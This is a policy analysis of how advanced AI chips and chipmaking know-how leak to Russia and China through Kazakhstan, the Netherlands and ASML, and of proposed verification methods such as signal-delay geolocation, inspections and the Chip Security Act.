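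The known leaks through Kazakhstan involved ordinary electronics. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that Kazakhstan's exports of advanced semiconductors to Russia had risen from $12,000 in 2021 to $3.7 million in 2022. "Advanced" here means the types of chips that Russia needs for its weapons. Many of these chips are cheap and are also used in cars and appliances. The 300-fold increase is strong evidence that Russian buyers had found a new route, but $3.7 million would have bought only about 120 H100s.

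Goods can also end up in Russia without ever reaching Kazakhstan. A truck carrying German electronics to Almaty may drive across Russia, and the driver can unload there. In May 2023, the Financial Times compared European export records with the import records of Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Armenia, and estimated that about $1 billion of goods with possible military uses had never arrived. Some of the gap could come from differences in how countries record trade. But this false transit would not appear in Kazakhstan's exports to Russia, and better Kazakh licensing would not stop it.

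Daryo's *Kazakhstan firmly follows Western sanctions against Russia* (2023) reports that President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev told the German chancellor in September 2023 that his country would follow the sanctions. By then Kazakhstan had also adopted its new export-control law, and it now has an electronic system for tracking controlled goods, as The Times of Central Asia notes. The system should make it easier to spot a company that imports electronics and can't account for them, but it is less useful against a company that never registers its goods. Recent customs data on the particular goods Russia wants would be better evidence of whether the controls work than a description of the software.

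### Licenses for Kazakhstan's supercomputers

Kazakhstan's two national supercomputers both use Nvidia H200s. The first started late because the government had to wait for an American export license, according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI. The license review gave BIS a chance to ask who would run the machine and to set conditions. BIS had no such chance with the servers that reached Shreya, because a seller needed no license to send them to India. If Shreya had been in Kazakhstan, the sale would have required a license, and someone would have had to explain to BIS why a pharmaceutical company wanted over a thousand AI servers.

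Much larger orders may follow. In November 2025 Kazakhstan announced an agreement to buy about $2 billion of Nvidia chips. In June 2026, ten days before it signed the Pax Silica Declaration, it agreed to a $10 billion package with Nvidia and Firebird, an American data-center developer. Kazakhstan Today (2026) reports that the US ambassador attended the meeting. The plan is to install 100,000 processors in Ekibastuz, a coal-mining city in north-eastern Kazakhstan, a few hours by road from the Russian border.

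If all 100,000 were GB300s, they would equal about 250,000 H100s. That is five times the Diffusion Rule's default allocation for Kazakhstan and nearly three times what the Commerce Department approved for G42 in November 2025. So far the project is mostly plans. RUSI describes the June documents as framework agreements, followed in October by an initial agreement to build a data center. The minister hopes to have 186 megawatts running in 2027, enough for about 74,000 GB300s.

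License applications for Kazakhstan have a presumption of approval under the November rule, but BIS can still attach conditions. US law keeps license applications confidential, so outsiders usually learn the conditions only if a company or government discloses them. The conditions on Kazakhstan's supercomputers are not public. Sensible conditions for Ekibastuz would cover who may rent the chips.

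Conditions on equipment would also be useful. RUSI notes that China supplies parts of several layers of Kazakhstan's AI industry, although the chips and the models behind its main Kazakh-language systems are American. Putting American chips and Chinese network equipment in the same building would create the same risk as Huawei's equipment did at G42.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

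Three weeks after joining Pax Silica, Kazakhstan became a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a Chinese-led organization with headquarters in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement there on July 16, 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes its purpose as promoting international cooperation on AI and ensuring that AI is beneficial, safe and fair. Unlike Pax Silica, WAICO is a formal international organization established by treaty. 38 countries had signed the agreement by November 26, when it entered into force according to Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*.

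Sources disagree about which countries belong to WAICO, as they do about Pax Silica. The Astana Times' *Why Kazakhstan's WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (2026) names Qatar among the founders, which would make Qatar the second country, after Kazakhstan, to belong to both groups. This is probably a mistake. The full list in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* includes Oman but not Qatar. Supercar Blondie is an unusual source for diplomatic records, but RUSI also wrote in October that Kazakhstan was the only country in both groups.

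Singapore had only received an invitation, though some lists call it a member too. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, told parliament on September 9 that the government was considering the invitation, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore considering invitation to join China-led AI bloc*. India was not among the founders either.

Kazakhstan hopes to gain influence over AI standards and attract more investment. It has offered to host WAICO's first meeting, and separately proposed a "Digital Bridge" with China for AI research, innovation and technology transfer. The Digital Bridge deserves more attention from export-control officials than WAICO. Kazakhstan's published summary of the WAICO agreement mentions no commitments on sharing data, computing power or controlled technology, according to The Times of Central Asia.

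### A letter telling partners to choose

In January 2026 Jacob Helberg, the architect of Pax Silica, rejected a "purity test" for members that work with China. He argued that a country that insisted on one would soon have no friends left, according to Fortune's *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (2026). He also thought minerals and chipmaking called for different levels of caution.

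By August the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 countries that had signed the AI Opportunity Statement. According to Martina (2026), *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, a Reuters report, the undated draft says that membership of Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It does not name China, but an American official told Reuters that countries "can't have it both ways".

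The department would not comment on a leaked document, and Reuters could not learn when it planned to send the letter. The letter had still not been sent on September 7, according to Azattyq Asia's *Pax Silica или WAICO* (2026), a report from Radio Free Europe's Russian-language service for Central Asia. American officials may have preferred to raise the matter in person. Azattyq Asia cites a report that Paul Kapur, the assistant secretary of state for the region, visited Astana in late August and expressed concern about Kazakhstan's membership of two "mutually exclusive" initiatives.

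Kazakhstan did not respond publicly and kept working with China. Four days after the Reuters report, the two countries' academies of sciences agreed to build an AI platform for scientific research, according to Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026). Tokayev then told Xinhua that his country's approach to fair access to technology was in line with China's. Kazakhstan still belonged to both groups on October 22, when RUSI published its commentary.

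Other governments were also reluctant to choose between the two groups. An aide to the president of Uzbekistan, a founding member of WAICO, said that his country would like access to both American chips and cheaper Chinese models. In October Secretary of State Marco Rubio visited Uzbekistan with about 200 American business leaders, so joining WAICO evidently had not stopped the United States from dealing with the country. Teo said that it was more useful to look at Singapore's overall relationships than to compare the two groups one to one. China's embassy in Washington accused the United States of politicizing trade.

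### Would exclusive membership reduce leakage?

Exclusivity could help in some cases. Klerk.ru describes WAICO as a way for countries to exchange experience and technology and run joint research and education projects. Engineers who work on American systems in Ekibastuz might meet Russian and Chinese colleagues through such projects and share some know-how. A government that gave up WAICO to stay in Pax Silica would also show that it valued American technology enough to annoy Beijing, and might then be more willing to investigate smugglers.

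But leaving WAICO would not change most of the routes described above. Kazakhstan would still be in a customs union with Russia. Its scientists would still have their agreement with the Chinese academy, which is separate from WAICO, and a Chinese company could still ask to rent chips in Ekibastuz.

Past cases don't suggest that WAICO membership is a good guide to risk either. India would have passed the test in the draft letter, even though Shreya had reportedly sent thousands of AI chips to Russia. Singapore, where Megaspeed bought its chips, would have passed too. Of the five countries on BIS's list of diversion risks, Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil helped found WAICO, while Singapore and Thailand did not. This comparison is a little unfair to the proposed rule, because the leaks happened before WAICO existed and countries with few chips, such as Kazakhstan, have had little to leak. Still,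 the rule would clear India and Singapore while penalizing Kazakhstan, so it sorts countries more by diplomatic alignment than by the strength of their controls.

The threat in the letter is also poorly matched to the problem. Excluding Kazakhstan from Pax Silica would not by itself cancel a BIS license, but the coalition could lose some cooperation on uranium and gallium, which carry almost no leakage risk. BIS could target leakage more precisely through the Ekibastuz licenses, by requiring the operator to turn away Russian and Chinese customers, keep Chinese equipment out of the server halls and account for every chip at regular intervals. Kazakhstan could accept these conditions without leaving WAICO.

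## The Netherlands and ASML: chipmaking tools and know-how

The Netherlands joined Pax Silica in the same week of June 2026 as Kazakhstan, but it already had strict export controls and is home to ASML, the only company that sells the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. Each machine weighs 180 tons and would be hard to smuggle. China can much more easily hire the engineers who know how to build and repair them.

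### Extreme and deep ultraviolet machines

A lithography machine uses light to print a circuit pattern on a silicon wafer. The narrowest lines it can print in a dense pattern depend mainly on the wavelength of the light, $\lambda$, and on how wide a cone of light the optics focus on the wafer, which engineers call the numerical aperture (NA):

$$\text{line width} \approx k_1 \times \frac{\lambda}{\text{NA}}$$

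The factor $k_1$ reflects how well the chipmaker controls the rest of the process, and 0.3 is a good value. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines for advanced work use 193-nanometer light. The best of them, called immersion machines, put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the NA to 1.35. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometer light, and the standard model has an NA of 0.33.

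$$\text{DUV: } 0.3 \times \frac{193}{1.35} \approx 43 \text{ nm} \qquad \text{EUV: } 0.3 \times \frac{13.5}{0.33} \approx 12 \text{ nm}$$

A chipmaker without EUV can get finer lines by exposing the same layer several times, shifting the pattern slightly each time. This is slow and wasteful. According to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, industry insiders think only about 40 percent of the chips on such a wafer work, compared with the usual 80 percent. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, still makes Huawei's AI processors this way.

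| ASML machine | Dutch policy on sales to China |
|---|---|
| EUV | Barred; ASML has never sold one there |
| Newer immersion DUV (NXT:2000i and later) | License required since 2023; sales largely barred |
| Older immersion DUV (NXT:1970i and 1980i) | Dutch license required since September 2024 |

The Netherlands controls exports under the EU's regulation on goods that have both civilian and military uses, and under additional national measures. The Dutch foreign ministry told Shah, Dey and Peverieri, in *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*, that equipment, components and technology need a license if the rules explicitly cover them. In April 2025 the government extended the controls to some measuring and inspection equipment.

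The Dutch adopted most of these controls under American pressure, usually some time after Washington asked for them. ASML legally used one such delay to speed up deliveries of DUV machines that the Netherlands was about to restrict. By one estimate, Chinese plants now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. Delays between allies can therefore cause leakage even when every company obeys the law.

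### How know-how travels

The EAR treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Suppose a toolmaker in California hires a Chinese citizen on a work visa to improve a controlled etching machine. The company may need a license before it lets her see the design files, but it wouldn't need one if she had a green card.

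EU law has no general equivalent to the US deemed-export rule. ASML needs a Dutch license to email a controlled drawing to Shenzhen, but it usually doesn't need one to show the drawing to a Chinese colleague in Veldhoven, because the drawing stays in the EU. If the technology came from the United States, however, showing it to a Chinese national in the Netherlands can count as a deemed re-export under US law.

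Even a Dutch deemed-export rule would have limits. It could keep a new employee away from certain files, but a retiring employee would still know what they had learned in 20 years of work. If the rule followed the American approach to citizenship, it would also treat a Chinese-born engineer who had become a Dutch citizen as Dutch.

Servicing is another route for leakage. ASML's technicians install machines in Chinese plants, repair them, update their software and help customers get better results from them. This work keeps the machines productive and can teach the plants' own staff. The Netherlands and Japan have resisted applying American limits on servicing to their own engineers, according to Bloomberg's *Trump team questions ASML over fears banned EUV chip machine reached China*. American toolmakers complain that this puts them at a disadvantage.

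Some know-how leaks through files. In July 2025 a Rotterdam court sentenced a Russian former employee of ASML and the Dutch chipmaker NXP to three years in prison for stealing trade secrets and breaking sanctions law. He had given a contact in Russia files on how to set up chip production lines, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-ASML Staffer Gets 3 Years in Jail for Stealing Trade Secrets* (2025). *Former ASML employee gets jail sentence for leaking tech files* (Vifflin, 2025) reports that his sentence was reduced because prosecutors did not prove that anyone had paid him.

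This is the best-proven Dutch case, and prosecutors could bring it because the man was within reach of a Dutch court. ASML had less success against a former engineer accused of taking its trade secrets to China. It won an $845 million judgment in 2019, but he filed for bankruptcy and kept working in Beijing with government support.

### The prototype in Shenzhen

The most serious reported leak of ASML's know-how led to a Chinese prototype EUV machine. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reports that former ASML engineers completed it in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen in early 2025. It generates EUV light but had not produced a working chip by December of that year. The Chinese government wants working chips by 2028, though people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

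The recruits included recently retired, Chinese-born engineers. One received an identity card in a false name along with his signing bonus, and recognized former colleagues who were also using aliases. China's drive to recruit chip experts from abroad, which began in 2019, offered signing bonuses starting at 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). Two Chinese employees still at ASML in the Netherlands said Huawei's recruiters had approached them.

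The project relied on equipment as well as people. It took parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the real buyer. It also used restricted components from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates take lithography parts apart and put them back together while a camera films each desk.

The account of the prototype relies mainly on two anonymous people, so outsiders cannot check how well the machine works. The evidence is stronger for the bonuses, which Reuters found in government policy documents, and for the work of Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology, whose team filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. The patents show that he is working on the same problem in China, but not that he took any secrets.

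Hiring has not given China everything it needs. The prototype's main weakness is its optics, because researchers have struggled to obtain mirrors like those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML. ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019. China can probably move faster because it knows the method works and has people who have done it before.

China is further along with DUV. A state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, has begun producing immersion machines, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. The company reportedly planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, far fewer than the 340 or more DUV machines already in Chinese plants. The new machines are also still far from matching ASML's.

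### Did an EUV machine reach China?

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told ASML's leaders he was concerned that one of its EUV machines might be in China. ASML denied it. After meeting Lutnick in April, the company had circulated a document in Washington that counted 314 EUV machines in operation worldwide and 26 out of service, with none in China. ASML said it could detect when a machine lost its connection and that customers could not move one without its help.

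Senior American officials told Bloomberg they had evidence that ASML had shipped China components that could be used in EUV machines, and special equipment for transporting them. They would not show the evidence or say whether they had seen any sign of a complete machine. ASML said it had never shipped China an EUV machine or any part specially designed for one.

Neither side has published enough to settle the matter, but a complete machine seems unlikely. Someone would have had to move 180 tons of equipment without ASML noticing and then run it without ASML's constant maintenance. Stray parts are much more plausible, and Reuters had already reported that the Shenzhen project was buying parts second-hand, which could be true even if ASML had shipped none. The 26 machines out of service would be an obvious place to look, since ASML's alerts about lost connections presumably don't cover a machine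 already switched off and dismantled.

### What the MATCH Act would do

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act is a bill to make allies adopt American controls on chipmaking tools, or have Washington impose them. A bipartisan group introduced it in Congress on April 2, 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 36 votes to 8 later that month. The revised text, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), has four main steps:

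1. Within 90 days, the Commerce and State departments identify the tools that China cannot make well in large numbers, and the Chinese plants that make advanced chips.
2. American diplomats ask the countries that supply such tools to adopt controls with "the same practical effect" as American ones.
3. After 240 days, or 300 with a waiver, the two departments certify that every supplier country has done so or list those that have not.
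4. The Commerce Department extends American controls to exports from the countries on the list.

The final step depends on American parts and technology. A foreign-made machine now generally falls under the EAR if more than 25 percent of its value comes from controlled American content, or if one of the foreign direct product rules covers it. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece in the newsletter Amuse on X, says the EUV machine ASML tried to sell to China during Trump's first term contained too little American content for Washington to block the sale. American officials had to persuade the Dutch government to block it. The bill would let the Commerce Department claim authority over a machine with any controlled American content, or with chips made using American technology, which would cover almost any modern lithography machine.

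The bill covers many more DUV machines than the Dutch controls do. It exempts plants in China that foreign companies already own and run, so a South Korean memory maker could keep equipping its existing factory there. It defines servicing broadly, including remote help, software updates, training and advice on maintenance. If an ally tightens its own controls enough, Washington can lift the American controls for that country, but must reimpose them if the ally later weakens its rules. This resembles the bargain the United States offered countries outside CoCom, except that refusal would now carry a penalty.

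The first version, the US House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), gave allies only 150 days and would have denied all licenses for servicing the designated plants. The House committee's version softened this to a license requirement. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed agreed on December 3, 2026, to attach the act to the annual defense bill. Like the committee's version, the attached version would require toolmakers to get American permission to service restricted machines but would not ban the work. Both chambers still have to pass the defense bill, which they have done every year for half a century.

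### Dutch objections and the case for servicing

The Dutch government objects mainly to American control over a Dutch company's exports. It calls the US MATCH Act's foreign reach "unacceptable" and prefers to judge each license application separately, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). It also fears economic damage and a worse relationship with Beijing. ASML could face penalties in either the United States or China, because Chinese decrees adopted in 2026 threaten foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions.

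China accounted for 29.1 percent of ASML's sales in 2025, according to Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, has warned that a full ban on servicing could cut revenue by 14 to 15 percent, or more than €4.5 billion based on 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion. Usual estimates of ASML's service revenue in China are only $1 billion to $1.5 billion, so Dassen is probably also counting lost machine sales.

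Dutch officials can point out that Washington was less strict with its own companies, since it licensed Nvidia to sell H200s to China in 2026. American officials accused ASML of helping SwaySure, a Chinese partner of Huawei, become more resilient to US rules, but gave no details. Washington already has the power to make ASML stop supporting SwaySure, but had not used it by June.

However, the act's supporters have a good argument about DUV machines, because Chinese chipmakers used them to get around the loss of EUV. A ban on new sales would come late, since China's two main memory makers have stockpiled enough machines for three years of expansion. Control over servicing gives more leverage over machines already in China. IO+ reports that without ASML's maintenance, the share of usable chips would start to fall within 12 to 18 months.

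A ban could also spread the know-how it was meant to protect. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography expert, told Hindustan Times that Chinese plants would probably pass their machines to Aishengna. Aishengna could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study their data. A plant that depends on ASML has a reason not to dismantle a working machine, and ASML's technicians can see whether the machine is still there.

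The softer version of the act is therefore better than the original, at least on leakage. Officials could approve repairs that keep ordinary chips in production and refuse help with advanced ones. They would still have trouble separating the two, because the same DUV machine can make a chip for a car or part of an AI processor. The act's delay is also a problem because it gives Chinese buyers another eight months to stock up.

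### A member that kept its own policy

During a visit to Washington in June 2026, Dutch trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma announced that the Netherlands was joining Pax Silica. IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026) reports that he also lobbied against the MATCH Act on that trip, including in a meeting with Lutnick. The dispute continued after the Netherlands joined, and on November 25 Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen told reporters in Beijing that his government was focused on making sure the act did not pass.

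So far there is little sign that Dutch membership has helped the two governments align their controls, though supporters can argue that it gives them a place to do so. The Netherlands blocked the EUV sale in 2019 and tightened its DUV rules in 2023 and 2024, before Pax Silica existed and mostly through direct talks with Washington. It has announced no comparable change since joining. It also did not sign the San Francisco Declaration in November, but neither did any other member that joined after India.

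A more skeptical reading is that membership lets a country look like a trusted partner without tightening its controls. This fits the Dutch case better, since the Netherlands joined the coalition without changing its policy on servicing. But it already had stricter controls on chipmaking tools than most members, and its membership did not persuade Congress to drop the act. Admitting a country with few existing controls on the same terms would be more worrying.

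The MATCH Act might make Pax Silica more useful for aligning controls. The State Department, which runs the coalition, would help decide whether Dutch rules had the same practical effect as American ones. The two governments would then have a deadline and specific questions to settle, such as which repairs ASML may carry out in China, whereas Pax Silica currently gives them neither.

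## Checking where exported chips are

In April 2026 ASML produced a document that accounted for all 340 of its EUV machines. Nobody can do the same for Nvidia's advanced chips, because there are millions of them and each fits in a suitcase. BIS learns where the chips are mainly from exporters' and buyers' reports, and occasionally from on-site checks.

### End-use checks and the officers who make them

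BIS calls its inspections abroad end-use checks. In a pre-license check, an officer finds out whether a buyer is genuine before BIS decides on the license. In a post-shipment verification, an officer visits after delivery to see whether the goods are there and whether the buyer is using them as declared.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement of Russia and Belarus Export Controls* (2026) describes how BIS checks exports abroad. BIS analysts pick suspicious shipments from shipping records, license files and intelligence reports. They notify the foreign government, the company or both, and an officer arranges a visit through the US embassy. Afterwards BIS rates the check favorable, unfavorable (signs of misuse or diversion) or unverified (the officer could not complete it).

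BIS made 1,509 checks in 2023, up from 1,033 in 2013, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), an audit for Congress. Kamlager-Dove (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33*, reports over 1,400 checks in 60 countries for fiscal year 2024. These totals include every kind of good BIS controls, so only some of the checks can have involved AI chips.

Few officers are available to make the visits. Kamlager-Dove counts 11 export control officers abroad in 2025, while Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reports 12. Kessler's *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026) reports that the number was 25 by July 2026 and that BIS wanted 65. The 25 may include funded posts that BIS had not yet filled.

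Kessler also asked Congress to raise the enforcement unit's budget from $122 million to $301 million, and said the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". The agents' workload supports this request. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025) puts the average agent's load at 26 cases and another 19 leads. GAO criticized BIS for having no long-term plan showing how many people it needed. According to GAO, the Commerce Department had no progress to report on the related recommendation in May 2026.

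Additional officers would still need permission to enter a site. American officials have no legal power to search a building in Malaysia, so the host government has to allow the visit and the company has to let them in. BIS's 2025 visit to Megaspeed, for instance, was voluntary. Asking for permission also gives a dishonest buyer time to prepare.

BIS can pressure governments that refuse checks. In October 2022 it announced that if a host government blocked a check for 60 days, BIS would start restricting the company concerned. Post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong then rose from 62 in fiscal year 2022 to 238 in 2023. China also lifted its pandemic travel restrictions that winter, so the threat was probably not the only cause.

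### Checks that nobody finished

In fiscal year 2024, BIS verified 174 of about 1.8 million shipments to China and Hong Kong, or roughly one in 10,000. The figures come from a second audit by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, published in June 2026, on enforcement in China and Hong Kong. BIS objected to a similar comparison in the Russia audit, arguing that most American exports pose no security risk. That is a fair point, but BIS also refused to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check, which would have given a better measure.

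The auditors' other findings are harder to excuse. Of the 642 checks that BIS had ordered in China and Hong Kong over five years, 99 were still open in its records, and officers had never carried out 23 of them. BIS's managers did not know this until the auditors told them, because the computer system could not send reminders. The Russia audit found that analysts were searching millions of shipping records largely by hand and with spreadsheets. They had failed to put 15 companies on an internal watch list after officers could not complete checks on them, and had taken nearly two years to add another.

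BIS defended its Russia checks by saying that nearly 20 percent had produced unfavorable outcomes, which it took as evidence that they were detecting violations. In the audit's table, however, BIS rated only 38 of the 676 checks unfavorable (6 percent) and another 94 unverified (14 percent). In most of the cases behind BIS's figure, then, the officer had been unable to reach a finding.

### How far away can a chip be?

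Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, look for methods that could be working within about a year without a much larger BIS. Grunewald works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The paper's most novel method estimates where a chip is from how quickly it answers a message:

1. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
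2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its maker built into it, and sends the result back.
3. The server checks the signature and records how long the answer took.

The random number prevents anyone from preparing an answer in advance, and the signature prevents another computer from answering in the chip's place. A signal covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber. The measured time includes the journey in both directions, so

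$$\text{greatest possible distance} = \frac{\text{round-trip time}}{2} \times 200 \text{ km per ms}.$$

Suppose a landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets a chip's answer in 6 milliseconds. The signal took at most 3 milliseconds each way, so at 200 kilometers per millisecond in fiber, the chip is at most 600 kilometers away. It could be in a data center in Johor, in southern Malaysia, about 300 kilometers from the capital. It could not be in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometers away, because an answer from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. A better cable would not change this conclusion, because even at the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 kilometers per millisecond, the chip could be no more than 900 kilometers away.

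Ordinary delays make a chip look farther away than it is. Cables rarely run straight, network equipment slows the signal, and the chip needs time to sign. If signing takes 2 milliseconds, the distance limit grows by 200 kilometers. A chip in Johor on a congested network might take 30 milliseconds to answer, which is also consistent with a chip in Shenzhen. A fast answer is therefore good evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow one is only a reason to investigate. The server can reduce false alarms by querying the chip many times and keeping the fastest answer.

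The method is better at ruling out China than at identifying which country chips are in. The 600-kilometer circle around Kuala Lumpur also takes in Singapore, much of Sumatra and part of southern Thailand. A landmark in Johor would narrow the circle, but no realistic measurement could tell Johor from Singapore, which is about a kilometer away across a causeway. This matters because, under American law, moving chips from one to the other is a re-export. The method would work better in Kazakhstan, because chips that answered a landmark in Ekibastuz within 1 millisecond would be within 100 kilometers of it, and so still on the Kazakh side of the Russian border.

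Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million to develop and that the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. The upper estimate for the servers is roughly the price of 420 H100s. Developers have already built a rough prototype for the H100.

The method works only when a chip is running and connected to a network, so it would have shown nothing about the restricted chips that American officials reportedly found still in their boxes at a Malaysian data center. A chip that stops responding may be broken, unplugged or being shipped elsewhere.

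### Visits, cameras and paperwork

The other methods for checking location rely on people and records. The paper rates how reliably each would catch a violation, but these ratings are the authors' judgment, not test results.

| Method | What a good result shows | Cost | Readiness | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal delay | A working chip is within a certain distance of a server | Up to $12.5 million a year, plus development | Prototype exists; Nvidia is developing its own version | High |
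| On-site inspection | The chips on a list are in the building that day | High, mostly staff and travel | In use | High |
| Random return request | A particular chip was close enough to reach an embassy quickly | Shipping, secure storage and trained embassy staff | New | High |
| Fixed cameras | Equipment in view has not moved | Lower than visits, after installation | Nuclear inspectors use similar systems | Medium |
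| Directed video walkthrough | The chips an auditor asks to see are there | Lower than visits, with no cameras to install | Needs some adaptation | Medium |
| Document checks | The seller's, carrier's and buyer's records agree | Low, since software can do much of the reading | Partly in use | Low |

For an on-site inspection, the company would send its license, inventory and floor plan in advance. Inspectors would then compare serial numbers in the building with the list. They do not have to check every chip. If a tenth of the chips were missing, a random sample of 30 serial numbers would include at least one missing chip with a probability of

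$$1 - 0.9^{30} \approx 96\%.$$

The same sample size works whether the building should contain 3,000 chips or 30,000. If only one chip in a hundred were missing, the inspectors would need to check about 300 to be similarly confident. But the calculation only works if the list of chips is complete, and Nvidia's tally for Megaspeed apparently omitted about 50,000 chips.

Serial-number labels can also be copied onto other machines. American prosecutors allege that the Supermicro defendants set up dummy servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers in place of machines that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to verify the identity of everyone they meet, check the labels for signs of tampering and make sure the machines run. The strongest test would be to switch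 on a few chips and verify each one's identity using its secret key.

Under a random return request, BIS would pick a serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship that chip to a US embassy or consulate, which would check it and send it back. Data centers routinely swap chips. In one study of 1,056 Nvidia chips, the operator replaced about 0.45 percent a year because of faults. The request would be more inconvenient for newer systems such as the GB300, where the owner would probably have to remove a whole circuit board. BIS would also need a registry of who owns which chip, which it doesn't have.

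Fixed cameras can watch a server room continuously. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear material with cameras in tamper-evident housings. In a data center, each camera would sign its footage with its own key and stay in view of another camera. In a directed walkthrough, an employee instead carries a camera through the building while an auditor gives unexpected instructions, such as opening a certain rack or holding up a code. Both methods have become less reliable as AI has improved at generating convincing video in real time, so the auditor's requests need to be unpredictable.

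Document checks follow a sample of chips through invoices, air waybills and warehouse records. Like CoCom's delivery verifications, these documents can be genuine and still not show where the goods went next. Digital signatures and timestamps would let anyone see whether a record had been altered later, but they don't show that the original entry was true. A warehouse clerk could still sign for 1,000 servers when only 900 arrived.

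### Why the authors combine methods

A determined opponent could defeat any one of these methods by interfering with the network or the landmark servers, forging documents, staging an inspection or extracting a chip's secret key. Avellar and Grunewald still think the methods are worth using, because each one makes smuggling more expensive and a smuggler would have to beat several at once. For example, a smuggler with a 40 percent chance of getting past each of three independent checks would have about a 6 percent chance of getting past all three (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4).

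Real checks would not be fully independent, because several of them compare chips with the same list, and a chip missing from that list might escape them all. The nuclear agency had a similar problem in Iraq, where its inspectors concentrated on the sites the government had declared and missed a secret weapons program. It now also looks at broader evidence about what a country is doing. For chips, that evidence could include electricity use, customs records and loan filings. Journalists found most of what the public knows about Megaspeed in customs records and loan filings.

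The more practical reason to combine methods is that their costs differ so much. Signal-delay checks could run continuously on every connected chip, video could occasionally confirm the results, and inspectors could visit the few sites that looked suspicious. A single chip that stops responding probably has a fault, but if 2,000 chips in the same building stop responding on the same night, it is worth sending an inspector.

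Even so, 25 officers could not handle many alarms. Avellar and Grunewald propose that private auditors accredited by BIS do much of the inspection work, but no accreditation system exists yet. If companies chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors would have a reason to be lenient, so BIS would need to assign auditors or repeat some of their inspections.

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

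Nvidia said in December 2025 that it was developing location software based on the same principle and would run the servers itself. The software was to work first on Blackwell chips. Customers could choose whether to install it, so a smuggler would leave it off. It would still help an honest operator show that its chips were where they were supposed to be, and a bank or BIS could reasonably ask why another operator had declined to install it.

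The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require advanced chips to have a location-verification mechanism before export. The department would have 180 days after the bill became law to do so, according to Legis1. Chipmakers would also have to report possible diversion, and the department would study further security measures, according to *Pass the Chip Security Act*, a Washington Examiner editorial supporting the bill.

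The bill requires techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when it becomes law but does not specify signal delay, so the department would have to decide how much proof to demand. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an early text, would also have accepted periodic on-site audits, or certificates from American companies that kept control of their chips. Such a certificate could be little more than a promise, so the bill's effect would depend heavily on the regulation that followed.

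The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on March 26, 2026, a week after the Supermicro indictment. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote, while Legis1 gives the result as 42 to 0. In July the Senate was expected to add the bill and the MATCH Act to its version of the annual defense bill, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). Congress had not passed the defense bill by early December.

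A mandate would do little about chips that are already abroad. Manufacturers could offer software updates for many of them, but anyone hiding a chip would refuse them. An alarm would not bring a chip back from Shenzhen, but it would let BIS stop the next delivery sooner than it did with Megaspeed.

### Objections to tracking

Nvidia's best-known objection is that tracking could weaken the chips' security. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill, quotes the company's slogan: "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a device, and a kill switch lets someone disable a chip remotely. The fund replies that the bill says it does not require any mechanism that hinders a chip's operation, including a kill switch or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area.

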